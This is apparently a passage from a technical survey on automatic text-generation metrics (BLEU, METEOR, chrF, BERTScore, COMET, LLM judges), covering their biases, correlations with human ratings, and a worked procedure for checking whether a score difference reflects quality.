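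Which model wrote the references mattered more than how many there were. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave 60.9%, worse than judging by length. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers and gave only 69.5% agreement. Agreement was also poor on mathematics, where correct answers can look quite different from one another. Chang and colleagues then trained models with BLEU as the reward, which makes any weakness in the references matter more.

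A model-written reference can also replace the human one. In *LLMs Are Not Scorers* (2025), a language model translates the source, and a neural model rather than an n-gram count measures how close the candidate is in meaning to that translation.

The main risk of using a model to write references is that they favour systems that write like it. This matters most when that model, or one trained on its output, is among the systems being tested. Casola and colleagues found that language models' summaries vary less than people's, so ten of them may cover fewer wordings than ten human ones. If the model writes references from the source text, any mistakes it makes also count as correct answers, whereas rewrites of a human reference at least start from a version that a person wrote.

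### When more references are worth paying for

Extra references are most useful for scores of single sentences, captions or short answers, where one synonym missing from the reference can decide the result. They are also useful for summaries, because one writer's choice of content can change the ranking. For a large translation test set, Freitag and colleagues' results support spending the money on one heavily paraphrased reference, used alone, instead of a second ordinary translation. Human paraphrasing is not always expensive. In an earlier version of Bawden and colleagues' study, *Explicit Representation of the Translation Space* (2020), the 2,500 human paraphrases took about 50 hours, or a little over a minute each.

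More references may not help if the systems are already as good as the reference writers. In a study by Casola and colleagues, people rated four language models' summaries of 48 documents about as highly as the human references. Adding references did not make the metrics correlate better with these ratings, although it had helped for older, weaker systems.

A researcher can run a small trial to test whether extra references are worthwhile, by collecting a second reference for each of 100 items and scoring the systems against each set separately. If the ranking of the systems is the same with both sets, more references are unlikely to change the conclusion. If the ranking changes, the original result depended on one writer's wording.

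A paper should state how many references each item has and whether the number is the same for all items. sacreBLEU's signature includes the number, as in "numrefs.1" for Freitag and colleagues' scores, but not where the references came from. The paper therefore also has to say whether people or a model wrote them, whether they were written from the source or from an existing reference, and, for a model, which version and prompt the researchers used. It also has to explain how the program combined the references. Kauchak and Barzilay, for example, based the brevity penalty on the shortest set of references instead of the closest length, which can change a BLEU score even when every n-gram count is the same.

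## Replacing exact word matching

Extra references give a synonym more chances to match, but each match still has to be exact. Other metrics relax that rule. METEOR also accepts words that share a stem or a meaning, and chrF compares short sequences of characters instead of words. BERTScore compares vectors from a neural network, and the newest metrics predict a human rating. Metrics that move further from exact matching usually handle synonyms better, but their scores are harder to explain.

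### METEOR and ParaEval

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, kept single words as the unit but broadened what counts as a match. The program works in four steps:

1. **Align the words.** It pairs each candidate word with at most one reference word. A first pass pairs identical words, a second pairs words with the same stem, and a third pairs words that WordNet lists as synonyms. If several alignments pair equally many words, it takes the one with the fewest crossings.
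2. **Combine precision and recall.** With P and R as the shares of candidate and reference words that have a partner, it computes a mean that gives recall nine times the weight of precision.
3. **Count the chunks.** A chunk is a run of paired words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. An exact copy is one chunk.
4. **Apply a penalty** that grows with the number of chunks, k, relative to the number of paired words, m.

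$$F=\frac{10PR}{R+9P},\qquad \text{METEOR}=F\left(1-0.5\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^3\right)$$

Later versions add a pass that pairs whole phrases from a table of paraphrases, and they give inexact matches less than full credit.

Suppose the reference is "the doctor quickly examined the patient" and the candidate is "the physician examines the patient quickly". The table shows the original METEOR score after each pass.

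| Passes used | Paired words | F | Chunks | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Exact and stem | 5 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Exact, stem and synonym | 6 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

BLEU-4 with exponential smoothing gives the same candidate a score of 0.19. If the candidate had "banker" instead of "physician", its METEOR score would be only 0.74, so METEOR, unlike BLEU, distinguishes a synonym from a wrong word.

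In a language with no synonym list, the score in the table would be 0.74, and with no stemmer either, it would be 0.53. METEOR scores in such a language are therefore not comparable with scores in English.

Listed synonyms can also be wrong in context. WordNet lists "floor" and "story" as synonyms, so METEOR counts "wage story" as a match for "wage floor", the substitution that ruined a sentence in Espinosa and colleagues' study. METEOR has no equivalent of the classifier Kauchak and Barzilay used to reject such cases.

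METEOR is lenient about word order. "The patient examines the physician quickly" reverses the roles but still scores 0.85, because all six words match and there is only one more chunk.

METEOR penalizes surplus text even less. Against a 20-word reference, a candidate containing only the first 10 words scores 0.53, while one that adds 20 unrelated words to the whole reference scores 0.91. Single-word F1 is 0.67 in both cases. Short texts score higher than on BLEU. For example, a seven-word sentence with its middle word changed scores 0.84 instead of 0. But a perfect one-word answer scores only 0.5, because a single matched word always forms one chunk, which brings the maximum penalty.

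In early tests on translations, METEOR's system-level correlation with human ratings reached 0.964, compared with 0.817 for BLEU on the same data. METEOR's best sentence-level correlation was 0.403, so even with broader matching, much of the disagreement between its scores and human ratings of single sentences remained.

ParaEval, which Liang Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2006 for evaluating summaries, matches multi-word paraphrases first, then single-word ones, and finally identical words. Its paraphrase table comes from translated texts. If translators render two English phrases with the same foreign phrase, ParaEval treats them as equivalent. This can match "put off" with "postponed", which a word-by-word synonym list may miss. ParaEval measures recall, so it needs summaries of similar length. Although it recognizes more paraphrases than ROUGE, it agreed with human judges only about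 as well.

### chrF

chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, counts sequences of characters, so it needs no stemmer or dictionary. With the usual settings, it removes spaces, counts n-grams of one to six characters, and averages precision and recall separately over the six lengths. It then combines the two averages with the ROUGE-L formula, setting β to 2 to give recall more weight.

A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and word bigrams.

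Words with the same stem share most of their characters, so a word with the wrong ending still gets partial credit. "Examines" scores 0.80 against "examined", and the Turkish "evlerinizde" ("in your houses") scores 0.55 against "evlerimizde" ("in our houses"). *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two Oshiwambo (Bantu) languages, makes chrF++ its main metric because BLEU gives too little credit for such near misses. However, chrF doesn't distinguish harmless wrong endings from those that change the meaning, as the Turkish one does.

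Synonyms with different spellings gain almost nothing. The following words are scored against "doctor":

| Candidate word | chrF |
|---|---|
| doctors | 0.93 |
| dictator | 0.26 |
| physician | 0.03 |
| banker | 0.03 |

Counting characters instead of words gives short texts many more units to match. "The nurse gave the patient a blanket" has four word 4-grams, but it has 30 letters and 25 six-character sequences, so a single changed word is very unlikely to produce a score of zero. That doesn't help when the reference is much shorter than the answer. The correct 12-word answer about *Pride and Prejudice* in Janiak and colleagues' study scores 0.19 on chrF against the reference "1813", barely above its ROUGE-L of 0.15. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.73 against "24 episodes", up from a ROUGE-L of 0.5, so its lead over the correct answer grows.

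chrF compares sequences of up to six characters, which cover little more than a word, so it detects changes in word order mainly at word boundaries. With "the dog bit the man" as the reference, it scores the false "the man bit the dog" at 0.73 and the correct passive, "the man was bitten by the dog", at 0.57, so it ranks them in the wrong order, as ROUGE does.

The choice between chrF and chrF++ depends on the writing system. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) uses chrF++ for most languages but plain chrF for Khmer, Burmese and Chinese, which don't put spaces between words.

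### Comparing meanings instead of strings

BERTScore replaces each token with a *contextual vector*, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the token and the words around it. It compares two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Each token takes the best partner it can find in the other text:

$$R_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max_{c\in C}\cos(r,c),\qquad P_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\max_{r\in R}\cos(r,c)$$

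The final score is usually F1. "Physician" now gets substantial credit for matching "doctor", and because the vectors depend on context, "story" in "wage story" should be further from "floor" than it would in a sentence about a building. A text no longer scores zero just because it has no matching 4-gram. But words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so their vectors can be close. The matching step ignores position, so word order affects the score only through the vectors. Surplus text still lowers precision, so the length problems of F1 remain in a milder form.

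Metrics trained on human ratings have no matching step. COMET-22 computes a vector each for the source text, the candidate and the reference, then predicts the rating a person would give. Its training data include ratings from the 2017 to 2019 WMT evaluations. Such a metric can learn which synonyms are harmless, or that moving a phrase matters in English but not in German, but only if its training prepared it for such cases. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* warns that COMET-22 had no Oshiwambo in its training data and treats its Oshiwambo scores as suggestive. Some trained metrics, such as CometKiwi, use no reference, an approach called *quality estimation*. An LLM judge can also work this way.

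### Where BLEU and chrF stand at WMT

WMT compares translation metrics with human ratings every year. *Nsanku* (2026) reports that trained metrics significantly outperformed BLEU in the 2022 evaluation, where BLEU ranked near the bottom. The results look different in the two latest rounds.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 14 language pairs with reference translations. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the official 2026 results for eight language directions.

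| Metric | 2025, segments | 2025, systems | 2026, segments | 2026, systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.543 | 0.770 | – | – |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word fragments) | 0.551 | 0.784 | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.489 | 0.849 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | – | – | 0.736 | 0.924 |

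A segment is a passage of several sentences. The 2025 segment figure is an accuracy, which measures how often the metric and the human raters agree on which of two translations of a segment is better, or that they are tied. The 2026 segment figure is a correlation between differences in metric score and differences in human rating for translations of the same segment. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) proposed this correlation. The segment columns therefore can't be compared across years. The system columns measure how closely the metric scores match the human ratings in the confidence they support that one system is better than another.

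In 2025, chrF and BLEU both beat COMET-22 at ranking systems and at ranking single segments. The LLM judge was best at ranking systems but worse than any of the overlap metrics at ranking single segments. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't fully explain it. They suggest that using fewer texts, which were also unusually long and difficult, may have contributed.

The researchers tested one explanation for why COMET-22 scored below BLEU at system level. Developers now train some translation systems to score well on metrics such as COMET, so those metrics overrate these systems. When the researchers kept only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, COMET-22's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU's 0.769, while BLEU and chrF hardly changed. This accounts for the gap, and it suggests that BLEU's present advantage exists partly because few developers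 try to raise their BLEU scores. The advantage would shrink if training on BLEU, as Chang and colleagues did, became common.

Overlap metrics also depended more on good references. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which raters placed the human reference above every system with pairs in which it ranked around tenth. When the reference ranked around tenth, the system-level figure was 0.152 lower for chrF and 0.151 lower for BLEU, but more than 0.15 higher for several judges that used no reference. The groups contain only five and three language pairs, which also differ in other ways, but the result is what one would expect from the formulas.

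By 2026 the best LLM judges led at both the system and segment levels, with a wide margin on segments. chrF still beat COMET-22 at ranking systems and was just behind it on segments. However, WMT (2026) announced that any references would now be machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. Such references can favour systems whose output resembles them, so these results don't show how chrF would perform with independent human references.

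Trained metrics aren't reliable on single passages either. *In the Blind* (2026) finds that MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET agreed with human preferences in only 56–58% of comparisons between translations of the same WMT 2025 segment. For literary translation by language models, overlap metrics broadly agreed with expert or reader judgements in only one of seven studies, according to a review cited in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026). The same article notes that quality-estimation metrics give higher scores to literal renderings of idioms, so a metric that uses no reference can still penalize a good free translation.

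### Length bias without n-grams

An exact copy of a reference scores 1 on BLEU whether it has 10 words or 500, but scores from trained metrics may vary with length. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether translation length affects quality-estimation scores, using professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages.

In their first experiment, they took the first five segments of each document, each one or two sentences long. They scored the first segment alone, then the first two together, and so on up to all five. They considered these translations error-free, so the score should have stayed the same. Every metric gave the longest passages a lower average score in every language, and about 80% of documents showed the downward trend.

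In the second experiment, a language model rephrased each translation in several ways. The researchers kept 1,759 pairs of versions that differed in length but that two professional annotators had independently judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric would prefer the shorter version half the time.

| Metric | Points lost from one to five segments, out of 100 | Shorter version preferred, from English | Shorter version preferred, into English |
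|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | – | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 8B as judge | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 as judge | 1.8–8.6 (Pro) | 40.6% (Flash) | 42.2% (Flash) |

On this scale, one minor error is worth 4 points. MetricX-24 therefore scored four extra segments as if they contained one or two minor errors. This was wrong for these translations, though it might be a sensible guess for ordinary ones, since longer texts usually contain more mistakes. The scoring error matters most when someone uses a fixed pass mark to filter translations, because good long ones will fail more often than good short ones.

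The second experiment supports a narrower claim than the first. Only MetricX-24 from English and CometKiwi into English favoured the shorter version in clearly more than 50% of pairs, while Gemini clearly favoured the longer version in both directions. Zhang and colleagues conclude more broadly that trained metrics tend to favour shorter versions, but with 844 pairs from English and 915 into English, chance alone moves these percentages by a point or two. The researchers had also discarded pairs on which the reference-based version of MetricX gave clearly different scores, which may have hidden some of MetricX-24's own bias.

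Researchers traced MetricX-24's falling scores to its training data, in which long translations without errors are rare. Larger versions of the model had the same problem. Training a model to predict errors per unit of length instead of total errors reduced the effect for passages of more than three segments. Giving MetricX a reference translation also reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

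### Judges and overlap with human summaries

LLM judges can accept a paraphrase that ROUGE would score low, and Santilli and colleagues found that one judged short answers about as consistently as people did. In summarization, LLM judges may even prefer candidates that overlap less with a human text. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine language models of roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters choose between a human summary and a machine-written one of the same article. To control for length, they used only the 562 articles with human summaries of 95 to 105 words, and asked the summarizing models for about 100 words. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. They measured overlap by averaging the machine summary's BLEU-1, BLEU-4, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores against the human summary.

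The judge models rarely chose the human summary. In more than 94,000 judgements, all but the smallest judge chose the machine summary more often when it overlapped less with the human one. This happened even when a one-billion-parameter model wrote the machine summary. When overlap was high, the choice more often depended on which summary came first. Mistral 7B, for example, consistently chose the machine summary in fewer than 25% of cases once average overlap exceeded 0.5.

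Part of this pattern is unsurprising, because a judge has little basis for choosing between two nearly identical summaries, so position is more likely to decide. To obtain enough high-overlap summaries, the researchers had models rewrite the human ones while keeping long phrases, so the high-overlap and low-overlap summaries also differ in how they were produced. Nobody rated the summaries by hand, so some of the low-overlap machine summaries may actually have been better. The experiment shows a systematic preference, but not how much of it is a mistake.

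The preference still matters for anyone who reports ROUGE alongside an LLM judge's scores. A summary written in a typical machine style that shares few words with the reference may score low on ROUGE and high with the judge for the same reason. Averaging the two scores would not remove either bias. Neither study tested the large models that now lead the WMT results as judges, so the size of these effects in current systems is unknown.

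### What exact matching still offers

Overlap scores still take little compute, and they stay the same from run to run if the program and its settings don't change. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* rescored translations from 2023 and 2025 together with those from 2026, using one version of sacreBLEU, so that changes in the program would not be mistaken for better translation. An LLM judge can give the same text different scores on different runs. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's judge scored each of 651 translations ten times, and the scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points out of 100. The judge was more consistent than ten human annotators, who differed by 15.6 points, but a difference of a point or two on a single text still means little.

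Not needing training data can also be an advantage for a metric. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) uses only chrF++ for translations into Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had shown that the organizers' main metrics were reliable in those languages.

Anyone can trace an overlap score to particular words, because a list of the matching n-grams fully accounts for the n-gram precision. Freitag and colleagues did this and found stock phrases among the matches. Some newer metrics also mark the errors they find, but *In the Blind* reports that xCOMET marked 9.4 times as many errors as a human annotator, so its marks need checking.

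## Checking whether a score difference reflects quality

Every metric misjudges some texts, but this changes which system ranks higher only if the metric misjudges one system's texts more than the other's. Suppose a perfect metric would give system A 30 points and system B 32. If unmatched synonyms lower both scores by 20%, A gets 24.0 and B gets 25.6, so B still leads, but by less. If they lower A's score by only 10%, because A shares more of the reference writer's vocabulary, A gets 27.0 and ranks above B.

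Two versions of one system usually lose about the same amount of score to differences in length and wording, because changing one component leaves the output's length and favourite phrases much the same. Systems from different teams are more likely to lose different amounts. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations using a large collection of human ratings. When one translation system was an improved version of the other, a lead of 2 BLEU points agreed with the ratings about 90% of the time. When the systems were unrelated, the same lead agreed only about 55% of the time.

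### Systems that BLEU undervalued

The earlier pair of translations about Iran's foreign minister came from the 2005 NIST evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems. The entry that people ranked first in that evaluation came sixth on BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted the adequacy and fluency ratings of seven entries against their BLEU scores, which were all between 0.38 and 0.52. They calculated R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight line fitted to the points explains.

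| Rating | R², all seven entries | R², without the top-rated entry |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.74 |

The other six entries were statistical systems that assembled translations from phrases. They were trained on the same collection of translated texts, and most were tuned to maximize BLEU. People who worked only in English produced the seventh entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. Their edits improved the English but didn't bring it closer to the references.

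Because people had helped to write that entry, Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second test using only machine translation systems. They translated French parliamentary proceedings into English with Systran, a commercial program based on hand-written rules, and with two statistical systems. They trained one statistical system on 14 to 15 million words in each language. They trained the other on 1/64 of that, about 230,000 words, so that the/smaller system's BLEU score would be just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 translations from each system. The BLEU scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, and Systran's was the lowest, but the judges rated Systran far higher than expected from its score.

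The statistical systems had an advantage on BLEU that had little to do with quality. They were trained on other parts of the same proceedings, so their output could include the stock phrases of parliamentary translators, which Systran presumably lacked. Callison-Burch and colleagues conclude that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar ones. They advise against using it to compare very different systems or to look for improvements that affect only a few sentences.

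### Captions that outscore people

The 2015 COCO captioning challenge scored human captions alongside those from 15 programs. According to *Show and Tell* (2016), which describes one of the programs, the human captions came 13th on BLEU-4, 11th on ROUGE, 6th on CIDEr (a caption metric that gives common n-grams less weight) and 3rd on METEOR. On a development set, human captions scored 21.7 on BLEU-4, compared with 27.7 for the program's first version and 32.1 for its second. But on another dataset, Flickr8K, raters scored human captions higher, giving them an average of 3.89 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.37 for the first version's captions.

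Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, made the comparison between people and systems fairer by scoring both against the same number of references. The systems still got higher BLEU scores.

| Task | References used | Human texts | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO image captions | 4 | 19.5 | 30.3 |
| VATEX video captions, English | 9 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
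| VATEX video captions, Chinese | 9 | 17.3 | 25.3 |
| NIST 2008, Chinese to English | 3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |

Detail is a likely reason. *SPICE* (2016) introduced a metric of the same name, which compares the objects, attributes and relations that two captions mention. The paper also correlated the 16 competitors' scores with crowd workers' judgements. "Overall" in the table is the share of a competitor's captions that the workers considered at least as good as a human-written caption.

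| Metric | Overall | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Competitors with more detailed captions tended to score lower on BLEU. If a person writes "a chipped blue mug beside a half-finished crossword", every detail missing from the reference captions reduces the share of matching words. A program that has learned to produce the most probable caption writes "a cup on a table", which may match several of the reference captions.

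The correlation of 0.05 probably understates how well BLEU ranked the programs. People rated the human captions far above the rest, while BLEU put them near the bottom. One such outlier among 16 points can greatly lower a correlation, as the edited entry did at NIST.

### One sentence for every video

Caglayan and colleagues also searched the training captions for the one that would get the highest BLEU score if a system gave it as the answer to every test item. For MSVD, a set of short videos with 670 test items and up to 41 references each, that caption was "A man is playing". It scored 30.6, compared with 47.9 for a strong model.

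An n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any of a video's references, whatever the rest of that reference describes. The next table gives the share of videos in which each n-gram matches. These shares are invented, but they are consistent with the sentence's real BLEU-1 of 73.8.

| Order | N-grams and share of videos with a match | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (100%), man (70%), is (100%), playing (25%) | 0.74 |
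| 2 | a man (68%), man is (64%), is playing (20%) | 0.51 |
| 3 | a man is (62%), man is playing (8%) | 0.35 |
| 4 | a man is playing (7%) | 0.07 |

The geometric mean is 0.31, close to the real score. If the video shows a man playing a guitar, all the n-grams match even though the sentence never mentions the guitar. If he is slicing an onion, "a man is" still matches. BLEU pools the counts across videos, so the many videos without a matching 4-gram don't bring the score down to zero. Each video has up to 41 references, and at least one is likely to be short, which keeps the brevity penalty small. The search used the test references, so 30.6 is the highest score any single training caption could achieve.

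Using the same sentence for every input works less well with fewer references. On COCO, which has five per image, the best fixed caption, "A pizza is sitting on top of a table", scored 9.1 against a real system's 34.4. But on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, replying "Where do you want to go?" to everything scored 3.8, while two real systems scored 4.5 and 6.2. Fixed sentences do much worse on CIDEr because it gives little weight to phrases that occur everywhere. On MSVD, the fixed sentence scored 0.15 and the strong model 0.78. A fixed sentence is therefore a useful control for captions and dialogue, as a length-only baseline is for answers and summaries.

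BLEU's dependence on common words can also hide serious errors. When Caglayan and colleagues replaced every "woman" with "man" in a set of human captions, BLEU fell only from 19.96 to 19.63. Replacing every "a" with a meaningless token lowered it to 9.20.

### What the reviews of BLEU found

Reiter judged the 284 correlations in his review by a standard from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a substitute such as viral load instead of a patient's health. Under this standard, a correlation of at least 0.85 is high, and one from 0.70 to 0.85 is medium. Only the system-level correlations for machine translation were mostly medium or high.

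At the WMT evaluations from 2007 to 2016, BLEU's correlation with human rankings of news translations varied widely, from 0.12 to 0.90 for German to English and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English to German. A switch from Spearman's to Pearson's coefficient in 2014 may explain part of this variation. Only one of the 34 papers Reiter reviewed compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the texts, and all its correlations were low or negative. Reiter therefore advises against using BLEU as the main evidence for a claim in a published paper.

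A high correlation can also be misleading. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, show that one or two very bad systems can produce it almost by themselves, because nearly any metric gives them a low score. To find such outliers, they start from the systems' average human ratings s and calculate

$$\text{MAD}=1.483\times\operatorname{median}_i\left|s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)\right|,\qquad z_i=\frac{s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

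A system is an outlier if its z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. With ratings of 50, 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, the median is 71.5 and the MAD is 2.22. The system rated 50 has a z of −9.7 and is the only outlier. The rule uses only the ratings, not the metric's scores, because removing systems on which the metric and the raters disagree would hide the metric's mistakes.

| WMT 2019 | Systems | BLEU's correlation | Outliers removed | Correlation without them |
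|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22 | 0.97 | 2 | 0.81 |
| English to Kazakh | 11 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.97 |

The Gujarati result goes the other way because most metrics overrated the outlier. This was a real failure of the metrics, and the higher correlation does not show it because it excludes the outlier, so it is best to report the correlation both with and without the outlier.

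### How large a lead has to be

Mathur and colleagues then compared systems in pairs. When a BLEU difference was statistically significant but below 3 points, people found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. For differences of 3 to 5 points, they found none in about a quarter. When the BLEU difference was not significant, people preferred one system in half of the pairs. Some of the pairs in which people found no significant difference may have differed slightly in quality, since more ratings can reveal smaller differences.

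Kocmi and colleagues had 6,530 pairs of systems in 94 languages. For each size of difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and counted how often the metric favoured the same system as the human ratings. They fitted a curve to the results for each metric:

$$f(x)=\frac{\varphi_1}{1+e^{-\varphi_2x}}$$

Here x is the difference in score, φ₁ is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and φ₂ sets how quickly agreement approaches that maximum as x grows. The table gives the score difference needed for each level of agreement.

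| Agreement with people | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 1.79 | 1.28 | 0.45 |
| 85% | 3.35 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 |

The BLEU figures imply that φ₁ is about 0.88 and φ₂ about 1. When the scores are equal, the curve gives 44% but the true figure should be 50%, so the curve isn't reliable for very small differences.

These thresholds average over related and unrelated systems. For a lead of 2 BLEU points, the estimated agreement on the curve is 77%, which is too low for two versions of one system and far too high for unrelated systems. Very few of the systems were large language models, so the thresholds may not hold for current systems.

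A large BLEU lead between unrelated systems is some evidence of higher quality, but a small one is weak evidence. Kocmi and colleagues advise researchers never to use BLEU or chrF on unrelated systems, though their own data suggest a milder rule. At WMT 2023, where different teams built the systems, BLEU ranked 81.5% of pairs as people did, not far below COMET-22's 84.7%. Many of those pairs probably differed by much more than 2 points, so this level of agreement may not hold for small leads.

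### Correct answers with low scores

Low scores for good answers are also easy to find outside translation. In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about French plant descriptions and asked a biodiversity expert to rate 100 of its answers. When asked for the colour of the hairs under a plant's leaflets, the model answered that the underside "is covered with semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs". The reference was "The hairs are white." The expert rated the answer 5 out of 5 for accuracy, but its BLEU score was 1.7 out of 100. Another correct answer scored 8.23 because the reference also described the tip of the leaf, although the question was only about the base.

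Across the 100 answers, the correlation with the expert's accuracy ratings was 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore. These correlations are low partly because the average accuracy rating was 4.74 out of 5, so there were few bad answers to detect. The sample was also small, and only one expert rated the answers.

Most of the examples printed by Nainia and colleagues show good answers scoring too low, although they warn that overlap scores make models look better than they are. The average BLEU of 51 does not show whether the scores are too high or too low, because BLEU is not a percentage of correct answers.

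### BLEU as a training reward

The most favourable recent evidence for BLEU comes from *BLEUBERI*, in which Chang and colleagues used BLEU to train language models to follow instructions. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with higher BLEU scores against a reference answer more likely. They used the 5,000 prompts, out of 50,000, on which the model's BLEU scores had been lowest. The table shows average results on four benchmarks. A reward model is a neural network trained on human preferences to score answers.

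| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with random rewards helped little or did harm, so the BLEU scores must have carried real information about quality. An LLM judge graded the benchmarks, so the gains from training with BLEU aren't just higher BLEU scores. On two of three question sets, the BLEU-trained 7B model also made more accurate factual claims than the one trained with a reward model, and it did about as well on the third.

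The human evaluation is weaker evidence. Two of the article's authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. The first rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%.

This success does not show that BLEU can rank different models. Training used BLEU only to compare one model's answers to the same prompt, where habits of length and wording are most likely to cancel out. The references were also good, and most of the prompts were writing tasks, where BLEU had agreed relatively well with reward models. For Llama, training the model to imitate the references directly worked slightly better than using them to calculate BLEU.

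### A checking procedure

In this invented example, a company is choosing between two systems to translate its customer emails. System A was trained on the company's past translations, and system B is a general language model. The test set has 1,000 sentences with one reference each, 20,000 tokens in all.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 19,800 | 20,600 |
| Precision, order 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
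| Precision, order 2 | 0.38 | 0.355 |
| Precision, order 3 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Precision, order 4 | 0.18 | 0.145 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.99 | 1 |
| BLEU | 31.9 | 28.8 |

A leads by 3.1 points. Before choosing A, the company makes five checks.

1. **Compare the lengths and the separate precisions.** Both systems are within 3% of the reference length, and only A has a brevity penalty, so length doesn't explain its lead. The unigram precisions are equal. B's output is longer, so it actually matches more words than A does (12,566 against 12,078). A's lead comes entirely from longer n-grams, which could mean better grammar or more of the company's stock phrases.

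2. **Read the texts behind the largest gaps.** The company sorts the sentences by the difference in smoothed sentence-level BLEU, hides the system names and reads 20 from each end of the list. Where A leads most, B's translation is correct but worded differently in 14 cases, such as "feel free to get in touch" for "please do not hesitate to contact us". B has made a real mistake in four, and both systems have in two. Where B leads most, A has left out a date or a condition in nine cases. Extreme cases reveal what causes the gaps but not how common the causes are, so the company also reads 20 sentences at random.

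3. **Test whether the difference is significant.** A program draws 1,000 sentences from the test set at random, allowing repeats, and computes both systems' BLEU scores on that sample. It does this 1,000 times. A leads every time, and 95% of the differences are between 1.8 and 4.4 points. The choice of sentences therefore doesn't explain the lead. The test can't detect a bias in the references, because every sample contains the same translators' wording. Nor does it show that the difference matters to readers. Kocmi and colleagues demonstrate with a neural metric that a larger test set makes the same difference more significant without making it any bigger.

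4. **Validate the metric on a human-rated sample from the same task.** Results from another task are a poor guide, since BLEU's agreement with people can differ even between the clarity and the accuracy of the same weather forecasts. With only two systems, a system-level correlation would be 1 or −1 whatever the data, so the company collects preferences instead. Bilingual raters see 200 random source sentences, each with both translations in random order. They prefer B in 96 cases and A in 64, with 40 ties. If the systems were equally good, a split this uneven would happen about once in 70 tests. Sentence-level BLEU favours the translation that the raters preferred in 78 of the 160 decided cases, no better than chance. The company chooses B. If it needs its stock phrases for legal reasons, it should tell the raters so and repeat the check.

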